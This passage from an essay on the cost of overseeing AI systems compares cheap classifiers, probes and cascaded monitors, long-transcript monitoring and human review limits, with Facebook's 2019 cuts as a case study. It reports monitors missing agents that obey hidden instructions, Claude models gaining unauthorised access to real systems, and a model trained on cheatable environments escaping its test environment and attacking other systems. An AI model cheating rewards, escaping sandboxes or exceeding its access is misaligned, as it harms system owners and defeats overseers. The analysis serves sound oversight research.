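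These error figures depend on how the researchers weighted each kind of mistake. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. This is sensible for a company that doesn't want to annoy its customers, but a probe can then score well overall and still miss many attacks. The probe they chose for further tests had an overall error of 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, twice as many as Flash.

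A developer can also reuse most of the model and retrain only a small part of it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of a Claude model's last layer to recognise requests about biological weapons and reused the other layers unchanged. The retrained layer detected slightly more than a separate classifier that would have added about 25% to computing costs. Their best cheap probe did about as well as a separate classifier that would have added 2%. Using either the retrained layer or the probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the total cost of monitoring more than tenfold, with little loss of performance.

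The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. Cunningham and colleagues used illustrative costs of about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe. They also tested both methods on attacks written against other classifiers, so the results don't show how well either would resist someone trying to defeat it. Testers did try to defeat their successor system, which makes its results more convincing.

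The cost per monitor matters most to a developer that wants to watch for many harms. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, designed classifiers small enough that a developer can run hundreds of them. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a large set of features, many of which people can interpret, such as "this is an offer" or "this is a personal name". Each classifier is a short logical rule that combines these features, using fewer than four on average. A rule for spam might require an offer somewhere in the message and no name at the end. The server computes each feature once for all the rules that need it.

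Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of these classifiers at once alongside a model with 9 billion parameters. The server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput, the amount of text it can process in a given time. Larger classifiers with the same access to the model's activations cut throughput to 66–81% of normal. Simple linear probes kept 95–96% when they used the same efficient method of reading activations, which means much of the efficiency gain doesn't require the logical rules.

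The test measured only the cost of running the classifiers on a single graphics processor, and many of the thousand classifiers were synthetic stand-ins. In separate tests on 24 ordinary tasks, such as spotting spam or clickbait, the small rules were right 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 83.8% for the best conventional probes.

A developer could afford to run 1,000 classifiers long before it could afford to act on all their flags, because each classifier adds its own false positives. If each one wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, together they flag 63% of harmless exchanges. To keep the combined rate at 0.05%, each classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless exchange in two million. None of the classifiers described here has come near that rate.

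### What the saving is worth

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A monitor that adds 24% to that bill would cost $576 a day, and one that adds 1% would cost $24. For 1,000 such researchers over 250 working days, the totals would be $144 million and $6 million a year. At the $20 an hour in the earlier example, $24 pays for 72 minutes of human review, which is not enough to read much of what one researcher's agents did that day.

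The 1% figure comes from a monitor for chatbot questions about weapons, so it may not apply to monitoring an AI agent that writes code. *StepShield* gives a rough idea of what an agent monitor would cost. It puts the price of checking each step with a language model at $0.0003, so $24 would cover 80,000 steps of an agent's work. With a much larger model at $0.015 per step, the same $24 would cover only 1,600.

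Falling prices strengthen the case. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A monitor that adds 24% to a developer's computing costs today would add 1.8% after one year and 0.14% after two if the cost of equally capable monitoring fell at that rate and the cost of producing the monitored answers stayed the same.

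Falling prices will make monitoring cheap enough to cover everything only if the monitor doesn't have to improve as fast as the model it watches. If the developer always needs a monitor that costs a quarter as much as its newest model, the overhead will stay at about 25%, however far prices fall. The overhead will also stay the same if the model's answers get cheaper at the same rate as the monitor.

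Some evidence suggests that a monitor can be much weaker than the newest models. In *StepShield*'s tests, GPT-4.1-mini caught 85% of harmful runs in time to intervene, while Claude Opus 4 caught 86% at 50 times the price. But Pramod and colleagues, who tested monitors with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters from one model family, found that how well small monitors work depends on the type of harm. When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, even the smallest monitor ranked harmful conversations well above harmless ones. When the agent was obeying an instruction hidden in an email or web page, recall fell from nearly 100% with the largest monitor to 46% with the smallest.

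Falling prices help most with harms that a model of fixed ability can already detect. As agents take on work that fewer people understand, checking that work may require a monitor capable enough to assess it, which will be one of the more expensive models.

### The cost of reading long transcripts

Agents create a different problem, because their transcripts can be very long. Suppose an agent works through 100 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole transcript every time a message arrives, it reads

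500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 500 × 5,050 ≈ 2.5 million tokens

This is 50 times as many, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. At 7.5 cents per million tokens, the OpenRouter price quoted earlier, the 100-message task costs 19 cents to monitor instead of less than half a cent. A 2,000-message task would cost about $75 instead of 7.5 cents.

The overhead as a percentage may rise much less than this, because the agent's own model also works from the whole conversation so far at each step, and its cost grows in a similar way. Servers can reduce both costs by caching, which means storing the results of text they have already processed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on caching to let the exchange classifier follow an answer as the model writes it. A probe avoids the problem altogether because it scores each token when the agent's model processes it. The full cost of rereading therefore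 applies only to a separate monitor that starts from the beginning at every step, and Pramod and colleagues note that even there the gap is usually smaller in practice than in the worst case.

#### Sending fewer steps to the expensive monitor

A cascade can reduce the cost further. In *StepShield*, pattern matching settled about three quarters of the steps. If the monitor in the 100-message example reread the transcript at only a quarter of the steps, it would read roughly 650,000 tokens, still 13 times as many as in a single reading. That total would still quadruple if the task doubled in length.

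The cheaper cascade was also much less accurate. On 216 test runs, half of them harmful, the language model working alone caught 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The cascade caught 76% and wrongly flagged 44%.

The pattern matching caused this, because on its own it flagged 78% of the harmless runs. Ordinary code often contains the same commands as an attack. In StepShield's cascade, the pattern matching could also label a step harmful without a check by the language model, so many of its false alarms became final. Anthropic's probe can only clear an exchange or pass it on, so its false alarms use a little computing and rarely affect a user. A cheap, inaccurate first stage can save money in either design, but only Anthropic's sends every alarm to a later stage for checking. Neither design catches the harmful items that the first stage clears.

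#### Reading less of the transcript, or reading it less often

The monitor could also read only the current message and the five before it. In the example, it would then read about 290,000 tokens, and the total would grow only in proportion to the length of the task. This may not make the monitor less accurate. In one of *StepShield*'s tests, a monitor that read the five previous steps raised 59% of its correct alarms within three steps of the first harmful action, compared with 55% for one that read the whole history. But these runs had at most 20 steps, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up over hundreds of messages.

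Limiting a monitor to a single message reduces detection more, at least on some tasks. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks that users had split into innocent-looking requests, while monitors that saw everything so far caught 94–96%. On instructions hidden in emails and web pages, recall was 82% with the current message alone and nearly 100% for a monitor that judged each of the agent's actions with the full history.

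A monitor can also read the whole transcript less often. Reading it after every tenth message takes 275,000 tokens, about a ninth of the original total, but delays detection. Pramod and colleagues measured how many messages passed between an agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harm. The median was 10 messages when a user had split up a harmful task, so a check after every tenth message would usually come in time. When the agent was obeying a hidden instruction, the median was 2 messages, and with a gap that short, a check would come before the harm was complete only about one time in five.

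The most promising arrangement is probably to have a probe score every token and a language model read the full transcript only when the score rises. This would respond quickly and cost little. Google's results suggest that a probe can find a small harmful passage in a very long prompt. But the prompts Google tested were mostly code with a harmful request inserted, and a series of individually reasonable actions may be much harder to detect.

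### Known harms and new ones

Developers train cheap classifiers to detect particular harms. Anthropic's probe targets questions about certain weapons, and Google's targets requests about cyberattacks. A service could run both on every exchange, but neither is designed to detect an agent quietly moving a customer's money, so recall for that harm could be close to zero despite 100% coverage.

Safety classifiers can have much lower recall on unfamiliar harms than on familiar ones. Pramod and colleagues tested two ready-made classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard caught 83% of the cases in which users had split up harmful tasks, and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. They caught only 49% and 24% of the cases in which agents obeyed hidden instructions, which neither classifier has a category for. Giving Llama Guard rules written for the benchmark raised its recall on the hidden instructions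 only to 52%.

A monitor can also test well because the test resembles the data used to develop it. The pattern matcher in *StepShield* wrongly flagged 19% of harmless runs from the templates that the researchers had used to develop its patterns, but 78% of harmless runs from new templates.

Language models that read written rules seem to adapt better. *StepShield* found that a language model detected one kind of harm almost as promptly after all examples of that kind were removed from its instructions. This favours a cascade that includes a language model, but only for the items that reach it. The first stage may clear every case of a new kind of harm, so that the language model never reads any of them. A developer can check for this by sending the language model a random sample of cleared items. In Anthropic's system, where the probe already sends it 5.5% of items, adding 1% of the cleared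 items would raise the cost of the second stage by about a fifth.

The usual reply is that new probes are cheap to make. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written from a set of rules, so people did not have to label each one. Anthropic used only about a quarter of the available examples for its later probe because adding more did not help. Once a developer has described a new harm, it could plausibly build a probe soon afterwards and run it on all its traffic at almost no cost. Someone still has to notice the harm, decide which cases count and write the rule.

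## The case that human attention is the real limit

In the worked example, the two monitors account for less than 1% of the cost of oversight. If both became free, the service would still have 500,000 flagged exchanges a day and 5,200 people to read them. Some people therefore see human attention as the real limit. They argue that even if screening becomes almost free, oversight will still be limited to the number of cases people can judge well.

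Catalini and colleagues argue that economic growth now depends less on intelligence than on "human verification bandwidth", the capacity to validate and audit work. In software, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their paper, AI systems write more code than any individual can realistically audit, and it often ships anyway. Cheaper computing may do little to change this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of 17 developers who supervise AI agents, reports that money and computing mattered little in how they did it. Most of the developers worked at well-resourced technology firms, 12 at the same one, so the finding applies to places where computing is already plentiful.

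### A threshold set by the size of the team

A developer could first decide how much harm it is willing to miss, set the monitor's threshold accordingly, and then hire enough people to read the flags. With a fixed team, the calculation runs backwards. If the team can read K flags a day and the service handles N exchanges, the threshold has to satisfy

r·b + f·(1 − b) = K/N

where r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, as before. When harm is very rare, almost all flags are false alarms, so f is very close to K/N. The size of the team and the volume of traffic therefore fix the false-positive rate, and recall is whatever the monitor can manage at that rate.

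With 500,000 reviews for a billion exchanges, the monitor in the example can flag one exchange in 2,000. If traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the monitor can flag only one in 4,000, so the developer has to raise the threshold. The table uses the earlier assumption that halving the share of flagged exchanges lowers recall from 90% to 70%.

| Exchanges a day | Reviews a day | Share flagged | Recall | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed |
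| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 500,000 | 0.05% | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 2 billion | 500,000 | 0.025% | 70% | 1,400 | 600 |
| 2 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 90% | 1,800 | 200 |

If the team stays the same, misses rise sixfold. A monitor that separates harmful from harmless exchanges more cleanly would miss fewer harmful ones. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, recall would fall only to about 86%, and the service would miss about 275 harmful exchanges a day. A monitor that blocks exchanges automatically, like Anthropic's weapons classifier, avoids this limit because nobody has to read its flags before it acts.

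According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its software for detecting money laundering, and from 2009 to 2014 it based the cap on staffing, not on how risky the transactions were. Staff sometimes investigated transactions that fell outside the limits, and they regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of these to the authorities, and in some tests as many as 80%. The employees responsible asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

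FinCEN, the US agency that enforces the reporting rules, found that the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts. When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions, it generated another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, about one for every 11 alerts. Its parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty.

### How much review a given reliability takes

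How large a team a company needs also depends on how well an AI system signals which of its answers are doubtful. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *READY or Not* with 16 AI agents that each audited 750 medical cases. In one type of case, the agent had to work out from an intensive care patient's record whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage.

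The researchers then modelled a simple rule: accept the verdict if the agent's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise send the case to a clinician. If s is the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and q the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of agent and clinician together is

R = s·a + (1 − s)·q

The review burden is 1 − s. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the test results supported the target reliability with 95% confidence.

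Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital group with 10,000 audits a year would need 3,920 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 2,960 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed fewer because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well an agent's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

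The ten-point gap is approximate because agents tend to reuse a few confidence values. The threshold therefore moves in jumps, and both agents overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

No clinician reviewed any cases for this analysis. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, which caps the reliability of any combination of agent and reviewers at 90%. For a target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. Reviewer accuracy also matters more for some agents than for others. Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 76% if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time.

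### What careful people miss

Reviewers who check an agent's work can do much worse than that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before handing in the work.

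They missed 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. One task involved totalling a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

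Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the code, so five more minutes might not have helped in the cases they missed. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but reviewers who never learn what they missed can't improve from feedback.

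The overall miss rate of 61% is a poor guide to other kinds of review, because the tasks were small, the stakes were low, and the share of participants who resolved a defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The confidence ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that a company can't find its reviewers' mistakes by asking them which cases they felt unsure about.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their outputs and need to supervise the agents while they work. Such supervision might catch more errors, but it would take even more of the reviewers' time.

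### Automation bias, fatigue and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product gives bad advice.

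Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. Among students, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this result with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

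Based on the X-ray figures, AI advice would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time. But a higher average is less reassuring in oversight, because the human reviewer is there mainly to catch the monitor's mistakes.

The evidence on decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse, is mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no such effect in medical judgments at a national telephone advice service. They point out that most earlier studies searched past data for patterns without fixing their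 analysis in advance, so their result deserves more weight. However, staff who take a new caller each time may tire less than someone reading hundreds of similar flags.

If reviewers do tire, sending them more cases can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who approves or rejects an agent's proposed actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. The result follows from the assumed rate of tiring, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with real people.

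Reviewers can be short of time even when they aren't tired. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people who saw a timer with people who didn't. In both groups, participants who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves worked faster than those who saw it afterwards, but over-relied on it more often. A company that shows reviewers the monitor's verdict first may therefore get through more cases with less independent judgment.

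The time people take to make a decision varies widely. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), research participants, who were not moderators with a quota, chose which of two social media posts moderators should review first. They took 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 seconds on the fifteenth, a drop the paper attributes to familiarity with the task. Facebook's moderators had less than two minutes per post in 2018. At 13.2 seconds per decision, one person can make about 2,180 decisions in an eight-hour day, compared with 44 at the 10.8 minutes programmers spent when they caught a silent defect.

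### Anthropic's backlog in spring 2026

Anthropic ran short of human review while training its models. It trains them partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, training can teach it to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and people decide what to do about them. This process oversees training rather than a deployed system, but the steps are similar.

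By spring 2026, Anthropic was running automated reviews of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and problems piled up faster than staff could filter them out or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has not published the length of the queue or the share of flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were rushed, used to false alarms or just mistaken.

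In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic imposed the freeze partly because of the backlog and partly because it had found that some training runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

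Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the Claude models' unauthorised access to real computer systems. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

This is good evidence that oversight can fall behind even when automated coverage is complete. The company caught up partly by stopping new work. It can pause its own production of training tasks for a month, but stopping customers' requests to a deployed service would mean closing the service.

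### Whether a company can get more judgment

Companies can hire more reviewers. U.S. Bank's employees asked for more resources and didn't get them, and prosecutors accused the bank of running its programme "on the cheap". In a case like this, the shortage of attention comes from a shortage of money, so cost pressure already explains it.

Attention becomes a separate limit when a company has the money to hire reviewers but can't quickly find people able to judge the cases. In the programming study, five beginners would have had to check each task to match one advanced programmer, even if their misses were independent. A company can reassign its own experts, but it then loses their other work. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. Naito accepts that hiring, training and better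 tools add capacity, but doubts that they can add it as fast as AI output can grow. If traffic in the worked example doubled every year, the service would need about 166,000 reviewers after five years instead of 5,200. Hiring therefore works well for a backlog of simple cases but poorly when difficult cases increase rapidly.

Summaries could let each reviewer cover more. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff used widely, describes a second stage of monitoring that removes 95% of the first monitors' flags. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying transcripts for researchers, who read about 50 a week. When Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four. During real use, the system surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions but missed two incidents in which the model accidentally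 deleted large numbers of computing jobs, even though a monitor had flagged both.

These results show that summaries and filters can greatly reduce what people have to read, but not that people judge a summarised case as well as a full one. The programming study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants often accepted work that merely looked complete.

The evidence is strongest for letting models settle routine cases, which is a smaller step than replacing human moderators. When Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would need about 77 years to read them. Finding known incidents is a limited test because it doesn't show how many unknown ones Claude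 missed. The medical audits also support this approach, but only at a modest target of 76%, where most of the agents that qualified left more than half their cases unreviewed.

When a model settles the routine cases, human review time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of cases left to review, because the difficult ones take longest. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flags take a person one minute each and the other ten take ten minutes each. A model that correctly settled the 90 easy ones would cut the reviewers' work by 47%, from 190 minutes to 100. If traffic then doubled, they would have 200 minutes of work, more than they started with.

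## Whether platforms cut review when budgets tightened

In 2019, shortly after doubling the number of people who worked on safety, Facebook planned to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech. The plan became public after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. A group of news organisations read the redacted copies that her lawyers gave to Congress.

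The three views imply different outcomes for a company like this. If cost pressure gradually weakens oversight, the company should cut review even when it can easily afford to keep it. If automated checks become good and cheap enough, they should replace human reviewers with little loss. If human attention is the limit, the company should run short of competent reviewers even where it is willing to pay for them.

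### How platforms built up human review

Facebook's parent company, Meta, told the US Senate that it had doubled its safety staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by 2018 and had more than 40,000 by 2022 (Meta, 2024). These totals include engineers and security experts as well as reviewers, and Wagner (2021) notes in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* that they also include outside contractors. In 2020, only 15,000 of about 35,000 safety staff reviewed content, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* with Facebook's chief technology officer.

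| Year | People working on safety | Content reviewers among them | Safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 20,000 | 7,500 | – |
| 2020 | 35,000 | 15,000 | – |
| 2021 | 40,000 | – | about $5 billion |
| 2022 | over 40,000 | – | about $6 billion |
| 2023 | about 40,000 | – | about $5 billion |

The 2023 figure was about 3.7% of Meta's revenue. Smaller platforms expanded too. Discord (2024), a chat service, told the same senators that its spending on safety staff rose from $2.4 million in 2019 to $4.9 million in 2020. It also spent $1.2 million on safety tools in 2019.

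Facebook's reviewers got no more time for each post, because the work grew as fast as the workforce. In 2018 they had at most 108 seconds per post. Barrett estimated in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that users and software were flagging more than 3 million items a day. If people reviewed all of these, 15,000 reviewers had about 103 seconds per item. VentureBeat reported that Facebook put its reviewers' error rate at 10%, which would mean 300,000 mistakes a day. Two years earlier the company had been aiming for less than 1%.

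According to NYU Stern, the business school that published Barrett's report, platforms outsource the vast majority of moderation to the kind of vendor that runs call centres, in countries such as the Philippines, India, Kenya and Ireland. This makes review easy to cut, because a platform can buy fewer hours from a vendor without announcing layoffs.

Facebook also changed the order in which people read flagged posts. It had long sent each report to a team that knew the language or the type of violation (Facebook, *Hard Questions*, 2018). By 2020 it no longer worked through reports by date. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that ranks posts by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to break the rules. If the system simply multiplied the three, a post with a 30% chance of breaking the rules and 100,000 expected views would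 rank far ahead of an equally severe one with a 90% chance and 100 views. When reviewers can't finish the queue, the lowest-ranked posts go unread.

### The cost-control notes of 2019

Platformer's *The tier list* describes an internal Facebook note from May 2019, "Maximizing the Value of Human Review". According to the note, Facebook was spending its budget for outside reviewers faster than planned because it had done so much enforcement early in the year. To get back within budget, it would have to reduce capacity, partly by not replacing reviewers who left.

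A second note, dated 6 August 2019, covered only hate speech. Aryan, Mukul and Singh, in *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, report that Facebook was spending over $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech, or about $104 million a year. A plan for the first half of 2019 had set a target of cutting that cost by 15%. The note's author told colleagues that more reductions were "coming no matter what we do" and asked how far the company could cut without losing its ability to review user reports and proactively look for hate speech.

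Hate speech review was the obvious place for Facebook to save money. Other problems produced more posts to review, but hate speech cost the most because it required reviewers who spoke the local language in every market. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* adds that the hate speech team relied on other teams' spare capacity for much of its work. When every team had to make cuts, they tended to cut that capacity first.

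The note proposed saving money by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts that software had detected, and fewer appeals from users whose posts the company had removed. Reactive work, mostly checking user reports, took 74.9% of the money. Proactive searches for hate speech took 25.1%, and appeals took 10.94%.

These shares largely determine where a big saving has to come from. A 15% cut to $104 million a year would have saved $15.6 million. Appeals cost about $11 million at most, so ending them would not have been enough. Facebook could have saved the full amount by cutting 60% of its proactive review or about a fifth of its reactive work.

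Facebook could easily have afforded not to cut. A Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick puts its 2019 revenue at $70.7 billion, so $15.6 million was less than two hours' revenue. The pressure came from how the company divided money among its teams. The August author wanted to cut hate speech review "in order to fund new initiatives".

It is unclear whether Facebook met the 15% target. The August author recalled that in the first half of the year the team had greatly increased the number of actions it could take with the same capacity, which sounds more like higher productivity than a cut.

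### Why user reports were the target

User reports looked like a poor use of reviewers' time because "at best 25%" of them led to any action. The May author argued that reviewers would do more good by looking for worse violations. This argument is reasonable, and Becker's account of enforcement would support it if reviewers did spend the time on more harmful posts.

But 25% is high precision for a flag. In the earlier worked example of an AI service, only 0.18% of the flags that reached people were right. User reports can also alert a company to posts that its software missed, a benefit the action rate doesn't measure.

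Facebook added hurdles for people reporting hate speech and began automatically closing some reports when few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe. It also changed its algorithm to ignore more reports, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Someone who helped write an internal report on the hurdles later conceded, "We may have moved the needle too far." Facebook told the Journal that it had since removed some of the hurdles.

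The hurdles also made Facebook's software look better. Facebook publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it. If software found 800 of 1,000 removed posts and users found the other 200, the rate is 80%. If the hurdles halve the number that users find, Facebook removes only 900 posts, but the rate rises to 89%. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of the Journal's report, makes the same point about Facebook's public statistics.

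### Facebook's reply and its figures

Facebook denies that it cut enforcement. A spokesperson told Aryan and colleagues that the August note "does not advocate for any budget cuts to remove hate speech", that the company had made no such cuts, and that its teams spent more hours on hate speech every year. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Bloomberg that the overall budget for fighting hate speech held steady in 2019. According to Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules*, the company told the Journal that it had put the savings into better algorithms.

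This reply is compatible with the leaked notes, because a company can keep its total budget steady while moving money from reviewers to engineers and reviewing fewer user reports. Facebook didn't answer when Aryan and colleagues asked how much it spent on hate speech review each year, so outsiders can't check whether spending on human reviewers fell.

The dispute about results is harder to follow, because each side relied on a different measure. All of these figures are from 2021:

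| Measure | Value | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive rate | over 97% | Share of removed hate speech that software found first |
| Automatic removal | 3–5% | Share of hate speech views that came from posts software removed |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | Share of all views on Facebook that were views of hate speech |

Facebook's staff estimated the share removed automatically by running the software on a sample of posts and having people judge the results. In mid-2019 a senior engineer put the figure at 2% and doubted that it could exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. For violence and incitement, the figure was 0.6% in 2021.

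A low removal rate also weakens penalties. One data scientist pointed out that if Facebook misses 95% of violations, a group allowed five strikes might commit 100 before it reaches the limit.

Stone replied that the 3–5% figure leaves out posts that people removed and posts that the software showed to fewer users. Facebook declined to tell Bloomberg what share of hate speech it demoted this way. Rosen (2021), then the company's vice president of integrity, argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that prevalence is the right measure because it counts what people see. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, and Rosen credited much of the fall to better AI systems.

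Rosen is right that prevalence is the best of the three measures. As Rosen acknowledged, the proactive rate can't measure what a company misses. But the fall in prevalence doesn't show that the 2019 changes were harmless, because Rosen's comparison begins in 2020, after Facebook had made them. Automatic removal can't explain much of the fall, since it accounted for so few of the views. Most of the fall probably came from demoting posts, from human review or from changes in what users wrote.

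Some of the missed hate speech also stayed up because of policy, and a larger budget would not have changed that. Facebook removes a post automatically only when its software rates it very likely to break the rules, to avoid deleting posts that describe or condemn abuse. Insiders told the Journal that the company's leaders worried more about removing too much than too little. In a company survey, users around the world ranked wrongful removals last among their concerns.

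### Which languages got the money

Facebook spent most of its effort where English is the main language. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that 84% of the company's effort against misinformation went to the United States. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) similarly reports that 13% of staff hours on misinformation went to the rest of the world. For hate speech, one internal report found that seven languages took nearly 60% of the training time, and English alone took a quarter.

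At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers of election protection. Brazil, India and the United States got continuous monitoring from dedicated "war rooms". In the lowest tier, which covered most of the world, Facebook would look at election material only if a moderator escalated it.

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company was following UN principles, which ask businesses to put the most severe problems first. Sissons also said that Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN works in six. A company with a limited budget has to rank countries, but in 2020 Facebook had no misinformation classifier for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, which it ranked among the countries at highest risk.

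The cost of a classifier helps explain this. Facebook's staff estimated that once a country became a priority, it typically took a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement there. Much of the cost of building a classifier is the same however many people speak the language. If one costs $1 million, that is a fifth of a cent per person for a language with 500 million users and 20 cents per person for Afghanistan's 5 million. A company that compares cost with the number of users will therefore leave small languages until last, even where the harm is worse.

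MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report, describes an internal review that found Facebook acted on only 0.23% of the hate speech in Afghanistan. Facebook had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build filters and had not translated its hate speech rules into Dari or Pashto.

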